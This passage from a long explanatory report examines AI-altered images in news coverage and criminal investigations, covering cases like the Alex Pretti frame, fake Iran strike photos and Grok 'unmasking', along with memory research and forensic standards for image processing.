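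MS NOW, the cable network formerly called MSNBC, showed this portrait on Monday 26 January during "Deadline: White House". Fox News reported that while it was on screen, the host, Nicolle Wallace, told viewers that Trump and his administration were "demanding once again that you not believe your eyes and ears". Wallace and Durbin made the same argument two days apart, each beside an altered picture.

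Viewers spotted the difference by comparing the broadcast image with the real portrait. MS NOW then changed the picture on YouTube and added an editor's note that the previous thumbnail was "an AI-enhanced image of Alex Pretti". *MS NOW Forced to Take Down ‘AI-Enhanced’ Image of Alex Pretti* (2026), on the website of the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly, is dated 27 January, so the correction took about a day. The note covered only the thumbnail, although the picture had also been on air.

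Critics accused the network of acting deliberately. The podcaster Joe Rogan argued on 28 January that "they made him handsome" so that people would feel more sympathy for Pretti. TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Mocks AI-Altered Alex Pretti Image Accidentally Aired by MS NOW* reports that Rogan wrongly assumed MS NOW had altered the image, and that a person familiar with the matter said it came from the internet. A spokesperson gave the fact-checking site Snopes the same account and added that the network hadn't known about the change. The evidence fits that explanation better than Rogan's, since International Business Times and the Daily Mail, which is not an ally of MS NOW, ran the same portrait.

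### Fakes from several sides

Both altered pictures of Pretti were based on something real, but much of what circulated alongside them was not, and it came from people with opposite politics.

Some users tried to discredit Pretti with an image of him pointing a gun at an agent, and others passed off photographs of different men, one in drag, as pictures of him. Thompson, Hsu and Myers report in *ICE shootings have exposed how AI is deepening America’s political crisis*, an overview for The New York Times, that the drag photograph drew 1.4 million views. An image in Pretti's favour, probably made by AI, showed him helping two veterans and drew a million views. Another Gemini "enhancement" of the struggle changed Pretti's face and removed a gun from an agent's hand, which set off further arguments.

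After an immigration agent killed another Minneapolis resident, Renee Good, on 7 January, someone used AI to add stickers to her car in a video, one of them apparently reading "Antifa Super Soldier". Other users asked AI tools to "unmask" the agent. Invented clips also circulated among opponents of the immigration agency, ICE, showing people shouting at its officers or throwing food at them. In *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026), Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, says that most of these clips probably came from accounts farming for clicks, and that some opponents of ICE may watch them as a kind of fan fiction.

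On 22 January the account of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, published a photograph of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong after her arrest. Minutes later the White House account also published an altered picture, a version of the photograph in which Levy Armstrong was crying. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) notes that video of the arrest showed no tears. Kaelan Dorr, a White House deputy communications director, replied to critics that the "memes will continue". Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, defended the post to Huamani by saying that people who are very online recognise a meme at once, but he conceded that a grandparent might not, because it looks real. This weakens his defence, since the original was a news photograph and nothing in the altered copy marks it as a joke.

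On 28 January a Facebook page posted a video of an agent running with Pretti's pistol as it fires, with a flash, smoke and sparks on the road. The caption called the video "AI enhanced" and explained that AI made the bullet easier to see. Duke (2026), in *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand*, compared it with the original, which has no flash, smoke or sparks, and argued that it should have been labelled "AI-generated". Duke took no position on whether the gun had misfired. The disclosure accompanied the video but suggested that AI had only made a real flash more visible.

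### Strike pictures from the war on Iran

During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, altered pictures reached newsrooms through news agencies, which editors had good reason to trust. In early March ANP, the largest news agency in the Netherlands, removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs from its database because it suspected that AI had altered some of them. Two days later the Dutch broadcaster RTL announced that it had used three of them on its website and app. The German magazine Der Spiegel then found one in its own coverage.

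*How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) traces the pictures to SalamPix, an Iranian agency. SalamPix supplied the French agency Abaca Press, which passed the images to agencies in several countries, and those agencies sold them to publishers. Under a German legal doctrine called agency privilege, publishers can generally rely on material from established agencies without checking it again. Relying on agencies is practical, since DW alone has received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day in 2026. But it also allows one bad supplier to mislead newsrooms in several countries at once, because each believes that someone earlier in the supply chain has checked the images.

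One of the pictures supposedly showed a street in Tehran after a missile strike, but the writing on a wall and on a car is in no language, and the walls of one building bulge. Baig and Kietzmann, writing for DW, acknowledge that DW had itself published SalamPix images. It removed all of them and put a correction under each article. Several agencies sent clients "kill notices", which are instructions to stop using a picture.

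The supplier's motives remain partly unclear. The Decoder reports that an Iranian photographer admitted to supplying pictures from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling their source. Abaca's chief executive called SalamPix's work sloppy, which does not rule out propaganda. Forensic tests for Der Spiegel found traces of Flux 2, an AI image generator, in a picture of an explosion in Tehran, but found no such traces in a photograph of Iranian schoolgirls from the same supplier.

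The Tehran Times, a state-aligned English-language newspaper, posted "before" and "after" satellite images of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian strike had supposedly destroyed. The post drew more than 950,000 views. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth capture from 10 February 2025, down to the positions of parked vehicles. The site is a US naval base in Bahrain, not Qatar. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026) pointed out that the "after" picture has buildings that are missing from the "before" one, and Google's checker found that Google's AI had made all or part of it. An AFP report in the Taipei Times (2026) had called the picture a fake by 10 March.

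Iran really had struck that base, and genuine satellite pictures show damage there. Someone who remembers the fake and later learns of the real damage may conclude that the fake was accurate or that the damage was invented. Commercial satellite companies had also restricted public access to high-resolution images during the war to keep armies from using them for targeting, so the public had fewer real pictures to compare with the fake.

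The nearest wartime parallel to the Pretti frame is an enhanced photograph of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from a jet. In the version that media outlets published, the pilot has four fingers on each hand. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* reports that the scene appears genuine, because a video of it was circulating from 2 March, satellite imagery confirmed the location, and Kuwait had mistakenly shot down three American planes that day. AFP also found an earlier, blurred copy of the same picture on Telegram. Another enhanced photograph, of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq, showed a far larger blaze than the original.

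### How fact-checkers found the originals

The checks on these pictures followed a similar order and consisted mostly of finding the earlier file. Snopes (2026) explains in its newsletter that it starts from verified video and works backwards, asking who took or posted a picture, in what context, and where and when it first appeared. For the Pretti frame, Roley ran a reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures online. It led to video that The New York Times and the investigative group Bellingcat had already verified.

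Thompson had to choose a copy of the video more carefully. Many copies were circulating, and people had brightened or sharpened a lot of them, so comparing the still with a random copy could have meant comparing two altered images. Thompson used a version from the news site Drop Site News that appeared untouched. Once Thompson had the right frame, it was simple to lay one picture over the other. Full Fact used the same second of footage and noticed that a man's boot at the edge of the frame had become something like a jagged rock in the still.

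The next step was to look for impossible details. In *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026), the detection specialist Oren Etzioni listed dislocated knees and arms, a rifle partly sunk into the ground, and granular asphalt where the real road had dirt and snow. These errors persuade readers because anyone can see them. But this part of the method will become outdated soonest, and it was already of little use on the portrait, where the only obvious error was some lettering on a shirt.

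Google's AI tools embed an invisible watermark, SynthID, in pictures they make or edit. PolitiFact found the watermark by uploading the Pretti frame to Gemini, and AFP found it in the pilot photograph and the picture of the Erbil fire. The watermark shows that a Google tool handled the file, but not what the tool changed. If AFP had relied on the watermark alone, it might have told readers that the pilot's capture never happened. The blurred copy on Telegram showed that the picture was an altered record of a real event.

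DW also asked ChatGPT for its own picture of the Kirk suspect, and the result was sharper and more detailed than the FBI's. The test shows how little effort such a picture takes, though not who made the viral image.

Even where the fact-checkers agreed on the facts, they described the Pretti frame differently. Full Fact called it enhanced, PolitiFact called it AI-generated and rated the claim that it was a real photo "False", and Lead Stories called it unreliable. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who examined the frame for AFP, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that people who call the picture "fake" can sound as if they are siding with the agents, when they only mean that somebody altered it. Naming the specific details that are wrong, as Thompson's check did, avoids most of this problem.

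### Comparing the cases

| Image | Maker | Sign of AI that survived | Who adopted it | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still of the Kirk suspect | Unknown user, with Grok | Visible Grok watermark | Washington County Sheriff's Office | Within about a day, by disclaimer |
| Sharpened Pretti frame | Unknown user, with Gemini | Invisible SynthID watermark | Senator Durbin | Two days after the speech |
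| Pretti portrait | Unknown | Garbled lettering | MS NOW and others | About a day at MS NOW |
| SalamPix pictures from Iran | Partly unknown | Visible errors | Photo agencies, RTL, Der Spiegel, DW | Weeks to years |

Most people who made these images are anonymous, and their motives are mostly unknown. The main exception is the ProjectConstitu account, which maintained that it was helping. That is also plausible for most people who sharpened the FBI's pictures, since they were answering a public appeal. The person who made the Erbil fire look bigger is harder to excuse, although a careless prompt could have done it. The White House and the Tehran Times, by contrast, published their pictures in their own names. But motive made little difference to how far a picture spread. The sharpened Pretti frame was useful both to people who wanted to condemn the agents and to people who wanted to defend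 them, whatever its maker had intended.

Labels survived in several cases but had little effect. The sheriff's office posted a picture with Grok's mark on it. The SynthID watermark in the Pretti frame was still readable after days of reposting, but only to people who checked for it. The caption on the misfire video also survived, but it misled people about how much the tool had added.

Most of the institutions made the same mistake of relying on a picture's wide circulation instead of tracing its origin. Durbin's office explained that the picture had been widely circulated, and MS NOW had taken its portrait from the internet. Neither explanation mentions any check of where the picture first came from. For the American cases, that check would have been quick. The FBI's photographs, the video of the struggle and the real portrait were all public. Farid had told AFP on 26 January that the frame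 was an AI enhancement, two days before Durbin held it up, and PolitiFact published its own finding on 27 January. An enhanced picture usually has an original that someone can find. The SalamPix pictures were harder to catch because an entirely invented scene has no original to compare it with, so a newsroom in that position depends heavily on its supplier.

Institutions corrected images fastest when many people were watching. The corrections were modestly worded and applied only to the institution's own copy, while other copies kept circulating. The White House never treated its picture as an error, and the warning on it came from a note on X. Nobody was checking the agency archives until ANP raised the alarm. DW then reviewed older SalamPix material and found deformed hands and misaligned windows in a photograph that supposedly showed a protest in the Iranian city of Mahabad in November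 2022, more than three years earlier.

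## Effects on witnesses, identification and police files

An altered picture can spoil evidence even if no lawyer offers it to a court. Someone who glimpsed the gunman at Utah Valley University may have seen the sheriff's Grok picture on Facebook the next day and later remembered Grok's version of his face. People searching for a suspect may wrongly identify a stranger who resembles an invented face, and an officer may file an edited copy in place of the original photograph. These errors are hard to find later because there may be no exhibit for the other side to challenge.

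### Memories that change after the event

The misinformation effect occurs when misleading information that people encounter after an event alters their memory of it. In the classic demonstration, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. According to *Visual memory*, a review of the field, viewers estimated 32 miles an hour when the question used the word "contacted" and 41 when it used "smashed". The wording also affected which visual details they reported a week later.

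*The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) describes an online repeat of a related experiment from 1978. Participants watched a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto and later read statements from other supposed witnesses, some of which misdescribed a traffic sign. Misled participants picked the right sign less often than the others. This could have happened without any change in memory if people reported what they thought the researchers wanted. The team therefore ran a second version with four answers and let participants bet points on their confidence. The effect shrank but did not disappear.

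In a third variant of the experiment, participants encountered the misleading version first and the true one second, and the effect disappeared. Wiechert and colleagues take this as support for theories in which later misinformation overwrites the original memory or blocks access to it, though they warn that the change of order may itself explain the result. Whether a memory is overwritten or blocked matters to investigators because a good interviewer might get around a block but could not recover an overwritten memory.

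Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested whether AI-edited images and videos can give people false memories. They randomly assigned 200 people in the United States to four groups of 50. Everyone looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. One group then saw the same photographs again. Another saw a set in which AI had edited 12 of the 24, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The other two groups saw five-second AI videos, made either from the original photographs or from the edited set. Finally, everyone answered a question about a detail of each original photograph and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

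The table covers the 12 photographs that had edited versions.

| Second set | Wrong answers out of 12 | Ratio to first group | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 2.3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| AI videos of the originals | 2.8 | 1.25 | 4.4 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 | 1.67 | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 4.6 | 2.05 | 5.4 |

Edited stills therefore led to about one and a half extra mistakes in twelve questions, and videos made from them led to nearly two and a half. The edits turned right answers into wrong ones without making people any more likely to answer "unsure". The four groups did about equally well on the 12 unedited photographs, so the edits probably caused the difference. Among the stills, changes to people had the largest effect, with 42% of answers about them wrong, against 19% in the first group. For changes to objects, the figures were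 21% and 16%. These breakdowns rest on very few photographs, but they suggest that a witness's memory of a face may be easier to distort than a memory of what someone was holding.

Participants made the extra mistakes even though the second set carried the label "AI-enhanced image" and the instructions had told them to expect filtered versions. Every group saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether it helped a little or not at all. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) similarly reports that deepfake videos still influenced viewers who believed the warning and knew that the video was fake.

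### From the laboratory to a crime scene

These findings don't show how often eyewitnesses make mistakes. Participants saw each photograph for about five seconds and answered questions soon after seeing the edits. A witness to a shooting sees one event, in person and probably frightened, and may see the altered picture hours later and then many more times. Pataranutaporn and colleagues expect repetition to strengthen the effect, but they did not test that, whether the false memories last, or whether a correction removes them. Participants did not have to pick a face from a line-up, and no one seems to have directly replicated the experiment.

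False images may also distort memory little more than false descriptions do. Lero, an Irish research centre, describes an experiment in which Gillian Murphy and colleagues showed people deepfake clips from film remakes that do not exist. Many participants "remembered" the films, but written descriptions produced false memories at similar rates. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, describes the effect of doctored photographs on beliefs about past events as small but consistent. A sharpened picture of a suspect may therefore mislead witnesses about as much as a rumour about his clothing.

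Changing a detail of a memory is also far easier than planting a memory of a whole event. In a well-known series of studies, researchers claim to have given adults false memories of getting lost in a shopping mall as children. Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* reports a re-analysis of the 2023 replication, which found that no participant had formed a fully false memory. This is only partly reassuring, because identifications depend on details.

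Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an American rape case from 1980 in which the victim picked out a man from photographs with little confidence. By the trial, after suggestive procedures and more information from the police, she was much surer. The jury convicted him, and months later new evidence pointed to someone else. No AI was involved, but the case shows how a witness can become surer while the evidence stays the same. The judge in the Puloka murder case had a similar worry about how an AI-enhanced video might affect eyewitness testimony.

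No publicly reported case seems to trace a particular witness's mistake to an AI-altered picture, so the harm to real investigations is inferred from experiments. Such a case would be difficult to prove because a memory has no source file that an examiner can check it against. The closest substitute is a statement recorded before the witness saw the picture. Police who take that statement early, and ask which pictures the witness has already seen, at least have something to compare with later accounts.

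### "Unmasking" a federal agent

The immigration agent who shot Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026 wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. Within hours, X users were asking Grok to remove it. Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, traced the resulting pictures to screenshots of one of those videos and found that no camera had recorded the agent without the mask. Only his eyes and forehead were visible, so Grok fabricated the rest of his face.

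NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the picture was circulating by late that Wednesday, along with a man's name. By Thursday morning, people were directing their anger at two men who shared the name but had no connection to the shooting. One, a business owner in Missouri, woke to find his Facebook page under attack. He told a local newspaper that he did not work for ICE and had 20 inches of hair. The other man's employer believed it was facing a "coordinated online disinformation campaign".

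The name may not have come from the image. Cooper and Farid (2026) write in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* that the unmasked image led to the misidentification, but NPR could not immediately establish where the name had come from. Someone may have compared the invented face with photographs online, or made up the name. Either way, the image attached a face to the accusation, which probably helped it spread.

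Social media users have kept trying to identify people with AI-altered images. In December 2025, while police searched for the gunman who had attacked Brown University, the Providence police chief, Oscar Perez, asked the public not to rely on AI-generated images. The Center Square's report on the briefing also reproduces an appeal from the same day for help identifying a second person, headed "ENHANCED PHOTO", with no explanation of the enhancement. In February 2026, Gizmodo described users putting security-camera pictures from the Nancy Guthrie ransom case through Grok. Such attempts are common, but the Good case is the clearest documented example of one harming strangers.

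### What happens when police search for an altered face

Face recognition software converts a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for known people. Police call the picture of the unknown person the probe image. The software typically returns the most similar people as candidates, and an investigator is then supposed to look for other evidence. According to *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), at least 3,750 American state and local agencies report using the technology, and some officers have described an unverified candidate as a "100% match".

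Cooper and Farid measured how AI unmasking affects face comparisons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, two real photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of two different people scored 0.04. They then removed the lower half of 400 faces and asked chatbots to complete them. ChatGPT's faces scored 0.34 against the originals, Gemini's 0.52 and Grok's 0.51, though they tested Grok on only 80 faces. The completed faces thus matched the right person better than a stranger's face did, as expected when the top half was real, but much less well than a second photograph would.

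Researchers had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the medical masks from pictures of 91 US senators, then used face-recognition software to compare the results with official portraits. When the software was set to accept one pair of strangers in 100 as a match, it failed to match 8.1% of the unmasked senators to their portraits. When it was set to accept only one in a million, it failed for 52.3%, compared with about 0.005% for two ordinary photographs of the same person.

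A police force that searches a million faces should expect around 10,000 wrong matches at the lenient setting. The strict setting reduces that to about one, but more than half of the searches would miss the right person. These figures may be optimistic, because the chatbots may have seen the senators' faces in training and the false-match rates come from photographs of real people. Cooper and Farid did not measure whether an invented face matches strangers more often than a real one does, which is what matters most to someone wrongly accused.

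The result also varies between attempts. When the researchers had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. A detective who kept trying until the software returned a plausible candidate would be picking one of several guesses.

Sharpening a blurred but uncovered face is less drastic, and the evidence on it is mixed. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (Das, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) tested it on real security-camera pictures. Without enhancement, the software named the right person 62.6% of the time. With four off-the-shelf enhancers, the rate ranged from 57.7% to 64.8%; two raised it slightly and two lowered it. Further training on artificially degraded photographs raised the best result to 70.1%, but the training pictures appear to have included the people in the test, which may have inflated that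 figure.

Norman and Farid found that using AI to restore every face made their line-ups less accurate overall, but corrected 9,749 of the 30,535 line-ups that the software had originally got wrong. In a real search, nobody knows beforehand whether the software will fail on the original picture. Searching with that picture first and keeping the result takes very little effort.

NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), guidance for people who run facial recognition searches, gives an example in which an original security-camera frame brought up the right person's mugshot with a low score. After AI sharpened the frame, the mugshot dropped off the list of candidates. NIST also warns that altered faces can bring up the wrong people with high scores, and that the tool's training data may affect a subject's apparent age or race. It allows such tools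 only with "extreme caution" and requires investigators to judge every candidate against the original picture.

That rule catches many errors, but only among the candidates on the list. If the altered face has kept the right person off the list, comparing the other candidates with the original image will not add that person. An innocent lookalike may also pass the comparison when the original is very blurred.

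*Peepers & Pixels* (2025) counts at least seven known wrongful arrests after police face recognition searches, but this count covers the technology in general, not altered probe images specifically. NIST knows of no research on how often investigators use generative tools in these searches. The laboratory evidence for lost matches is good, but wrongful arrests from AI-altered faces remain a plausible inference.

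### The Westbrook drug photograph

In June 2025 police in Westbrook, Maine, seized fentanyl and methamphetamine from a house, and an officer photographed the evidence. Before the picture went on Facebook, the officer asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge, according to the Sun Journal. ChatGPT also redrew the evidence. Bangor Daily News (2025) reports that the words "Diablo" and "Suboxone" became unreadable, some packages shrank and other items disappeared.

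A police department posted an AI-altered photo of seized drugs at 7 p.m. on Sunday 29 June, and hundreds of commenters pointed to the gibberish on the packaging. Shortly before 11 a.m. on Tuesday, the department insisted that "this is NOT an AI-generated photo" and suggested that the drug dealers' supplier might have used AI to design the packaging. By 12:50 p.m. it had admitted the mistake and published the original (Reed, *Police department apologizes for sharing AI-altered photo of seized drugs*).

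The comments raised the alarm, but the department had an innocent explanation for the strange lettering, because officers do find gibberish on illegal drug packaging. The officer settled the matter by showing a captain the original photograph. If ChatGPT had spelled "Suboxone" correctly while removing the same items, perhaps nobody would have asked to see the original.

The drugs themselves were a second safeguard in Westbrook. *Maine police department apologizes for AI-doctored evidence photo* (Patkin, 2025) reports that the department invited journalists to inspect them. The police chief then stopped the department from posting evidence pictures and began revising its social media policy, but he planned no specific AI training.

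In the well-documented Westbrook case, police accidentally altered their own evidence photograph. An officer made the altered copy for publicity, and nobody has reported that it reached prosecutors or affected the charges against the six people arrested. If the officer had saved the edited picture over the original, it could have damaged the case file.

### What an agency would have to keep

To undo such an error, an agency needs the source file, preferably with a hash computed before any editing, and the altered copy exactly as it went out. Running ChatGPT again with the same request would probably give a different picture, so a second attempt could not show what the first had changed. Westbrook deleted its first two posts but published the altered and original photographs side by side.

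A log should record the tool, the instruction, the date and the person who used the tool. The agency should also record who received the altered copy, a step that people probably forget. Replacing the file does not undo its effect on a witness who has already seen the altered copy, or correct a list of seized items that a colleague wrote from it.

A mistake in a police report can affect a case long before trial. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that the report is often the only official account of an incident and shapes decisions on detention and plea bargains. A defendant may plead guilty without anyone checking the photograph behind the report.

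Errors in a report can also change what its readers remember. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-written police report on it. Those whose report contained errors remembered the incident less accurately. The effect on how people perceived the incident was strongest among participants who identified with the police. Asking readers to look for mistakes largely worked as a safeguard, and so did having them watch the body-camera footage, though that is possible only if the agency still has it.

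## Forensic standards for clarifying images

Forensic examiners routinely brighten, sharpen and enlarge pictures, so processing an image does not by itself make it unusable as evidence. SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines* (February 2016, still current) permit processing if the examiner preserves the original, works on a copy, documents the steps and presents the result as a processed image. The *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Processing* (2021) from ASTM, an American technical standards body, sets nearly identical conditions. Under both, examiners should also avoid artefacts, the false marks that processing can leave, when these could mislead a reader.

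### What an examiner may change

Examiners may adjust brightness, contrast and colour, crop, sharpen, filter out noise and correct lens distortion. The limits depend mostly on how heavily an adjustment is applied. According to SWGDE, light sharpening leaves an accurate picture of the scene, while heavy sharpening may not but can still help someone interpret a small detail. An examiner could therefore use a heavily sharpened crop to read a van's number plate but shouldn't present it as an accurate view of the street.

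Examiners may also reverse a blur if they know what caused it. If a van moved twelve pixels to the left while the shutter was open, they can build a filter that undoes a twelve-pixel smear. Noise and any mistake about the movement limit the result. ASTM and SWGDE warn that restoration cannot replace information the camera lost completely.

Enlarging an image needs care even with ordinary formulas. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (version 1.1) advises considering the nearest-neighbour method for small objects, such as a weapon in someone's hands. This method only repeats recorded pixels, so the blocky result shows how little the camera captured. Bicubic enlargement would give the same pixels a smooth outline, which a viewer might mistake for the object's real shape. The advice applies well to the disputed object in Alex Pretti's hand.

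### The procedure, step by step

The examiner starts by securing the source file. Version 1.1 of SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Forensic Video Analysis* recommends a write blocker, a device or program that lets a computer read a disk without changing it. SWGDE replaced that version with version 2.0 in December 2025. British police follow much the same routine under *DIMP v3.0*, the UK government's imaging procedure. They define a "master", store it securely and make working copies from it.

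Next the examiner computes a hash of the source file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba5fb0a30e. Capitalising the first letter changes a single bit of the stored text, and the hash then begins 185f8db32271fe25. Any change to a file flips half of the 256 bits on average. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether a file has changed, but not whether someone altered one pixel or a whole face. It also can't link a reposted video to its source, because the platform's compression rewrites the file.

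The examiner then makes a working copy, checks that its hash matches the original's, and does all processing on that copy. The examiner should save intermediate versions in a lossless format, since each save in a lossy format such as ordinary JPEG discards more image data.

The examiner logs every operation and its settings in order while working. The order matters because steps can destroy information. For example, brightening a pixel with a value of 200 by 100 gives 255, the maximum, and darkening it by 100 then gives 155. Darkening it first and then brightening it returns it to 200. How much an examiner must write down has traditionally depended on the picture's purpose. Under *Best Practices for Documenting Image Enhancement*, older guidance that SWGDE still cites, a general written procedure is enough for pictures that only show what a witness saw, but examiners should document the techniques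 in every case when experts will analyse the picture.

A second examiner should be able to repeat the work from the log. Under ISO/IEC 27037, a 2012 international standard on collecting and preserving digital evidence, a process is repeatable if the same method and tools give the same result again, and reproducible if different tools also give that result. Bicubic enlargement generally meets both tests because every program uses much the same formula. In practice the check may be lighter than a full repeat, since SWGDE asks laboratories to make an effort to have a comparably trained analyst review the results independently.

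Finally, the examiner labels the result as processed and keeps it with the original. Courtroom televisions and monitors can still alter the image by resizing it to fit the screen, often without any indication. SWGDE therefore advises preparing exhibits at a known magnification and bringing both the "before" and "after" versions.

### One van, two methods

Suppose the woman who filmed the van at dusk hands over her phone. An examiner copies the video, hashes it and finds ten frames in which the plate is visible but smeared. SWGDE's order of work is to correct problems with the file first, then problems with the camera, and to treat small details last. The log might read:

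| Operation | Setting |
|---|---|
| Extract frames 212 to 221 | Lossless stills, original size |
| Brighten the shadows | One curve for all ten frames |
| Align the frames on the plate | Shift for each frame recorded |
| Average the frames | Ten frames, equal weight |
| Enlarge the plate | Bicubic, 400% |
| Sharpen | Radius 1.5 pixels, amount 50% |

After clarification, the examiner can read the first three characters of the van's plate, narrow the fourth to 8 or B, and make out none of the rest. The examiner should report exactly that, because "inconclusive" is sometimes the only proper answer, as SWGDE acknowledges. Police can still search the vehicle register for white vans whose plates fit either reading.

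Meanwhile a stranger takes a screenshot of her post and asks a chatbot to make the plate readable. He gets back a full plate in crisp characters, the fourth of which is an 8. The new image shows no sign that the fourth character was in doubt, though nobody has learned anything new about it. He has no source file or hash, only one sentence in a chat history, and he may not know which version of the model answered him. If he asks again he may get a different plate, just as repeated requests to unmask the same senator gave different faces. His plate could be right, but someone would need the original video to check.

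### When there is no source file

Investigators of wars and massacres often have to work from an online post instead of the phone that recorded the footage. The uploader may be anonymous, in hiding or dead, and asking for the original may put a witness in danger. The Berkeley Protocol, first released in 2020, gives investigators a procedure for such material. An investigator who finds the van video online would save the web address, the page's source code, a full-page capture, the video file and any metadata that came with it. The investigator would also record the comments, the uploader's details, the investigator's own name, the time of collection and a hash.

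Under the Protocol, investigators should collect content in its native format, or as close to it as they can, and document any conversion made during collection. They then examine the source (who posted the video, and whether that person could have been there), the file's technical properties, and the content, such as landmarks and weather. As in a police laboratory, they keep an untouched evidentiary copy and analyse a working copy.

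This procedure protects the video only from the moment of collection. If an investigator saves a sharpened frame by mistake, the hash will show only that the frame has not changed since it was saved. The Protocol predates consumer AI image editors, but its search for the earliest copy is still the best defence against them. An investigator who finds both the woman's post and ten sharper versions should clarify the image from the post, and keep the sharper versions only as evidence of what people were sharing.

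### Where the standards bodies stand on AI

No SWGDE, ASTM or NIST rule covered here bans AI enhancement outright, and SWGDE has not endorsed it for court. SWGDE's *Current Documents* page lists dozens of texts, some as recent as July 2026, but the only title that mentions AI is a 2021 overview of AI in video analysis, which is an informational snapshot. SWGDE's resizing guidance is more useful. It urges caution with machine-learning methods because it can be hard to identify and replicate what they did. A prosecution expert in the Puloka murder case put SWGDE's position more strongly than the written guidance does, testifying that the group had cautioned against using such tools in casework.

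ASTM's image guide applies to any processing, so an examiner who used an AI tool would have to meet its general conditions. ASTM (2025) has also begun drafting a standard for AI in forensic laboratories, saying that no minimum requirements exist. ISO/IEC 27037 covers how to handle evidence but not how to enhance it. A newer ISO standard on forensic analysis (ISO, 2025) covers keeping records, departing from procedure and validating methods, all of which would apply to an AI tool.

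The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) set out to standardise video enhancement through a project called S-FIVE. Amped Software's *S-FIVE project releases a ton of useful resources* (2015) announced the first draft of the project's manual, and ENFSI published the finished version in 2018. That manual and ENFSI's *Best practice manual for the forensic examination of digital technology* (2015) both predate chatbots that edit pictures, so European examiners have to apply general principles.

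Forensic standards most clearly allow AI-clarified images for investigative leads. NIST's guidance on face searches, for example, allows cautious use of generative tools if investigators judge each candidate against the original picture. In his 2023 talk *Deep Learning for Image and Video Forensics*, Martino Jerian also argues that investigative and evidentiary uses have different requirements. He runs Amped Software, which sells forensic tools, so he has a commercial interest in how the two are separated. The distinction is still sensible, because detectives can check a guessed plate against the vehicle register before anyone relies on it.

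The standards are weaker for images enhanced only to generate leads. Version 1.1 of SWGDE's video guidance excluded processing meant only for leads, and gave the wanted poster as an example. Generating leads is the main reason to enhance images during a manhunt. A force could therefore run a suspect's face through an upscaler and publish it without falling under the guidance, which would have required a log. Resch warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that police may use AI to generate leads and never tell the defence. However, SWGDE advises in its image guidelines that courts may order the disclosure of any image, processed or not, which gives officers a good reason to keep a record even for a poster.

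### Validating a tool that gives different answers

A laboratory validates a method by testing it on material with known answers before using it in a case, to learn how often and in what conditions it fails. Most consumer enhancement tools have never been tested this way for forensic use, according to Resch.

Most generative models start from random noise, so they return a different picture each time. If the model runs on a laboratory's own computer, the examiner can usually get the same picture again by fixing the seed, the number that determines the noise. This answers much of the complaint about replication, but it doesn't make the picture more accurate. The picture is still one guess, and another seed might have produced a different plate.

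When an AI tool is run repeatedly on the same image, it is more informative to check whether the information in the results varies than whether the pixels do. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) says a comparably trained person should be able to extract "comparable information" from the image, which doesn't require identical pixels. Twenty runs that draw a car's bumper differently but agree on its license plate might well meet that standard.

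Repeated runs of a tool can agree and still be wrong. Suppose a tool reads a character correctly in 90% of test runs. If it has an independent 90% chance of being right on every run, whatever the plate, a majority vote over five runs will be right about 99% of the time. But if it is always right on nine plates in ten and always wrong on the tenth, voting won't help, and the runs will agree even on the plates the tool gets wrong. A laboratory can only tell these cases apart by running the tool many times on each of many different plates.

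The number of different plates also limits what a test can prove. If a tool makes no mistakes on n independent plates, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the tool's error rate is below roughly 3/n, which is 1% for 300 plates. Running 30 plates a hundred times each would produce 3,000 results but support a limit of only about 10%.

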